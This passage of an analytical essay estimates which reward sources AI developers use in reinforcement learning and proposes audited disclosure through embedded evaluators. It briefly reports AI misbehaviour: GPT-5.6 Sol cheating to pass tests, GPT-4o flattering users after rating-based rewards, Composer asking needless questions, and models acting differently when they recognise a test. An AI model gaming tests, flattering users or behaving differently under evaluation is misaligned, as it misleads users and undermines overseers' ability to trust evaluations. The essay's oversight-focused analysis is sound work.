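which is a probability of 87 per cent. If all three rest on one press report, the ratio of 3 applies only once. The odds are 0.75 and the probability is 43 per cent. The outsider has gone from thinking the hypothesis slightly less likely than not to being fairly confident of it, without learning anything new.

Partly dependent evidence falls in between. If the second and third sources each did some checking of their own, and each justifies multiplying the odds after the first source by 1.5, the odds are 1.69 and the probability is 63 per cent.

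This mistake is easy to make in a field where a few newsletters and news sites supply most of the facts. For example, several publications repeat the estimate that Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year on American data, but two of them attribute it to the same Forbes investigation. The outsider should trace each item to whoever first observed it before multiplying anything.

Independent observers can also report dependent evidence. One person might notice that a model writes long answers, and another that it flatters users. Both habits could come from a single preference model, so the second observation adds little to the first. The same is true of a job advertisement and a vendor contract that belong to one project.

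### Two cases with known answers

#### Composer before the announcement

Cursor announced in March 2026 that it was training Composer on users' responses. An outsider looking for evidence of this in February would have found little beyond changes in Composer's answers. At the likelihood ratio of 1.8 given earlier, these changes would have raised the probability of live training from 20 to 31 per cent.

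The other indicators would have helped even less. Extra reinforcement learning could explain Composer 1.5's better test scores, and the gains from live training were too small to show up on coding tests. Anyone who noticed Composer's needless questions would probably have taken them for caution.

The best clue was Cursor's 2025 account of training its Tab feature on users' reactions. If having done this for one product quadruples the odds that a company is doing it for its agent, the account raises the probability from 20 to 50 per cent. Adding the changing answers raises it to 64 per cent. Most of the increase therefore comes from what Cursor chose to publish about a different product. Without that account, the outsider would have thought live training unlikely.

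The answer is still only partly known, because Cursor has not said how much of Composer's training came from live use. The earlier estimates put users' share at 9 per cent or nearly 90 per cent, depending on the size of the run, and the threshold for the open-world hypothesis lies between the two.

#### Step 3.5 Flash without its report

StepFun published the types of reward it used for Step 3.5 Flash, so outsiders can test the other indicators against a known answer. From those indicators alone, they would probably have guessed unit tests for code, simple programs for logic puzzles, some kind of preference model for open-ended requests and rubrics for research reports, and all four guesses would have been right.

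Outsiders would probably have guessed wrong about how StepFun graded maths and science. Answers in these subjects are easy to check against a key, which suggests an automatic verifier, but StepFun used a language model. The trained model's habits might not have revealed the mistake. Padding and confident errors usually point to a language-model grader, but StepFun should have suppressed both by marking down long answers to open-ended requests and giving zero to those with fabricated citations.

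The correct guesses are also less impressive than they look, because no indicator in the table is specific to StepFun. The guesses come from knowing what most developers do, and an outsider would have made the same ones about almost any model released in 2026.

The published report doesn't settle which hypothesis is true, because StepFun withheld the sampling probabilities for the three kinds of training round. If the three were equally common, reasoning and preference prompts would each account for about 44 per cent of attempts. A reward model scores the preference attempts. Even if programs scored every tool-use attempt, they would also need to score seven-eighths of the reasoning attempts to reach half of the total, which is unlikely because a language model grades maths and science. If reasoning rounds were three times as common as each of the others, programs would need to score only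 five-eighths of the reasoning attempts, which is quite possible. Counting tokens instead of attempts would also change the answer.

Two cases are too few to validate a method. A method that guessed correctly half the time would get both right a quarter of the time, and the results here were mixed. Both developers are also unusual in having published enough to make the check possible, and someone who already knows the answer tends to find the clues that lead to it.

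To validate the indicators properly, outsiders would have to record their estimates for many models before the developers published anything, then compare those estimates with the developers' reports. Even if twenty out of twenty estimates were correct, the true error rate could still be about 14 per cent.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The same approach can give a rough estimate for three large developers, starting from prior probabilities of 20 per cent for open-world signals and 40 per cent for each of the others. The likelihood ratios are judgements, like the table entries.

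For OpenAI, the main evidence for open-world signals is that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. This deserves a ratio of only perhaps 2, because OpenAI never made clear whether the ratings were fresh, it withdrew the update, and the evidence is more than a year old. The flattery users saw and OpenAI's two posts about it concern the same episode, so they count once. OpenAI's permission to train on consumers' chats adds almost nothing, because a company that uses ratings as a reward needs some such permission anyway.

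None of the indicators shows whether OpenAI relies more on verifiers or on graders. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is weak evidence that it was rewarded for passing tests. The goblins and the accidental grading of chains of thought show that OpenAI used model graders or preference models, but not how much.

Anthropic's terms also allow it to train on consumers' chats, which gets a ratio of 1.5. But the terms exclude business and API customers, and Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила інструменти, які дозволяють компаніям бачити, що саме вони отримують* reports that Anthropic does not by default train new models on business users' answers to its in-app surveys. A ratio of 0.7 seems fair for these exclusions, so the two ratios nearly cancel. Anthropic's reported plan to spend $1 billion on training environments shows that it wants a lot of closed training, as nearly every developer does.

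The evidence on Google is the thinnest. It trains on consumers' chats unless they change a setting, which again scores 1.5. Google could also learn from Docs, Sheets and Maps, and Kourabi and Patel believe it eventually will, but that is a forecast. AlphaProof's use of a proof checker is weak evidence about Gemini, which is a separate system.

| Developer | Verifiers | Graders and preference models | Open-world signals |
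|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 40% | 21% |
| Google | 36% | 36% | 27% |

The evidence doesn't rule out any of the three hypotheses for any of these companies. For OpenAI, it leaves all three equally likely. The figures for Anthropic and Google come mostly from the starting assumption.

In his closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer recommends stating assumptions openly and asking whether different ones would change the conclusion. In this case they would, because with a ratio of 1 for OpenAI's use of ratings, the probability of open-world signals would stay at 20 per cent, and with a ratio of 4 it would rise to 50 per cent. The differences between the three developers are smaller than this range, so they don't support a ranking.

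Heuer also has analysts list future observations that would change their minds. For OpenAI, the most useful observation would be a statement of how users' ratings now affect rewards. For Anthropic, it would be new terms allowing the company to train on business customers' sessions. For Google, it would be evidence that people's edits in Docs affect Gemini's rewards.

### How developers might respond to being watched

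Developers that know they are being tracked can change what they show, and they will probably start with the signs that are easiest to change. A company can write its terms more broadly than it needs to, so that it can later change its training without changing them. It can advertise for a "reinforcement learning engineer" and explain the specific work only at the interview, or hire through brokers whose workers sign confidentiality agreements.

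In the earlier example, finding an advertisement for an online-learning researcher raised the probability of heavy live use from 20 to 56 per cent. If half of the heavy users then learned to hide their advertisements, finding one would raise the probability only to 38 per cent, and finding none would lower it to 17 per cent instead of 12.

A developer worried about regulators might hide that it trains on users, while one looking for investors might exaggerate how much it does, since a product that improves with use sounds valuable.

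Developers' voluntary accounts of their own mistakes are probably the most vulnerable source. If critics use every such account against the company that wrote it, developers will write fewer, and outsiders will lose better evidence than any they could collect themselves.

Models that recognise a test may also behave differently, though not always better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Outsiders therefore can't correct for this by assuming that every test makes a model look better than it is.

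### The smallest disclosure that would replace inference

Most of this guesswork would be unnecessary with a short table for each model showing the number of reinforcement-learning tokens by reward source. The figures here are invented.

| Reward source | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Automatic verifiers | 52 |
| Model graders | 26 |
| Preference models | 10 |
| User-behaviour signals | 11 |
| Real-world outcome signals | 1 |

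This developer would fall under the open-world hypothesis, because users and real results supply 12 per cent of the tokens, even though verifiers supply more than half. If the table measured compute instead of tokens, live use would look smaller than it is.

If several sources score the same episode, the developer should list that combination in its own row of the table, or it could hide a small but influential reward inside a large one. A preference model that the developer keeps retraining on users' current reactions belongs with user-behaviour signals. If the released model learned by imitating other models, as Step 3.5 Flash did, the developer should list those models' tokens separately.

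Developers will object that this gives away commercial secrets. OpenAI withheld the size of its run from Redwood Research's readers for that reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly. The total is probably the sensitive part, because it reveals the budget for reinforcement learning. A developer could publish only percentages, which would be enough to choose between the three hypotheses, and show the total to someone it trusts.

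### Who could check the figures

An evaluator with access to the training logs could check a published table by picking 1,000 tokens at random and looking up what scored the episode each one came from. If the developer claimed that 11 per cent of tokens came from episodes scored by users, about 110 of the sampled tokens should come from such episodes. A count below 91 or above 129 would be surprising if the claim were true.

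The evaluator would also need to know that the logs were complete. By the earlier formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so 100 trillion logged tokens should take about 8 × 10^25 operations. If the chips' records showed 1.2 × 10^26 operations for reinforcement learning, a third of those operations would be missing from the logs.

The best candidates for this work are embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The two companies have since made different amounts of progress.

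#### Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture first, and acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

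METR, a non-profit, joined on 15 October with much broader access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have Anthropic hardware and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

METR is probably the outside group best placed to check a reward mix, but two of the exclusions would limit what it could verify. It can't see customer data, so it could count the tokens that Anthropic labelled as coming from users but might not be able to read the sessions to confirm the labels. It also can't see the model architecture, and without the number of active parameters it would struggle to check the logs against the chips' records.

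#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Access at OpenAI | Could it check a reward mix? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Relevant code and data, results of reinforcement learning with their rewards, some checkpoints | Possibly, if OpenAI agreed to add it |
| METR | Checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement-learning run | Partly, and for one run |
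| Transluce | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts | Unlikely |
| Goodfire | Model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Unlikely |

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that a developer should be able to defend. Only the first, that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers, comes close to the question of rewards. The pilot adopted all four claims, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo is to receive training results that include the rewards. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific claims, and a table of tokens by reward source would be unusually easy to test this way.

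The conditions would still limit what the public learned. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

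Critics think the access falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

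Employees are another possible check, but they may be reluctant to speak. OpenAI fired three in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly accused OpenAI of shrinking Apollo's assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that the evaluators had access to the company's largest run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI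 refused.

The run in dispute is a reinforcement-learning run, so Apollo may already have the records needed to count one model's tokens by reward source. A count from that run alone would leave out any live training OpenAI does elsewhere or after release. Negotiations were continuing, and neither company had given a date for Apollo's final report.

Google does not appear to have announced embedded evaluators, so the likelier route there is through a regulator. The European Commission could ask for the token table as part of the technical documentation it can already request, though it would have no duty to publish Google's answer.
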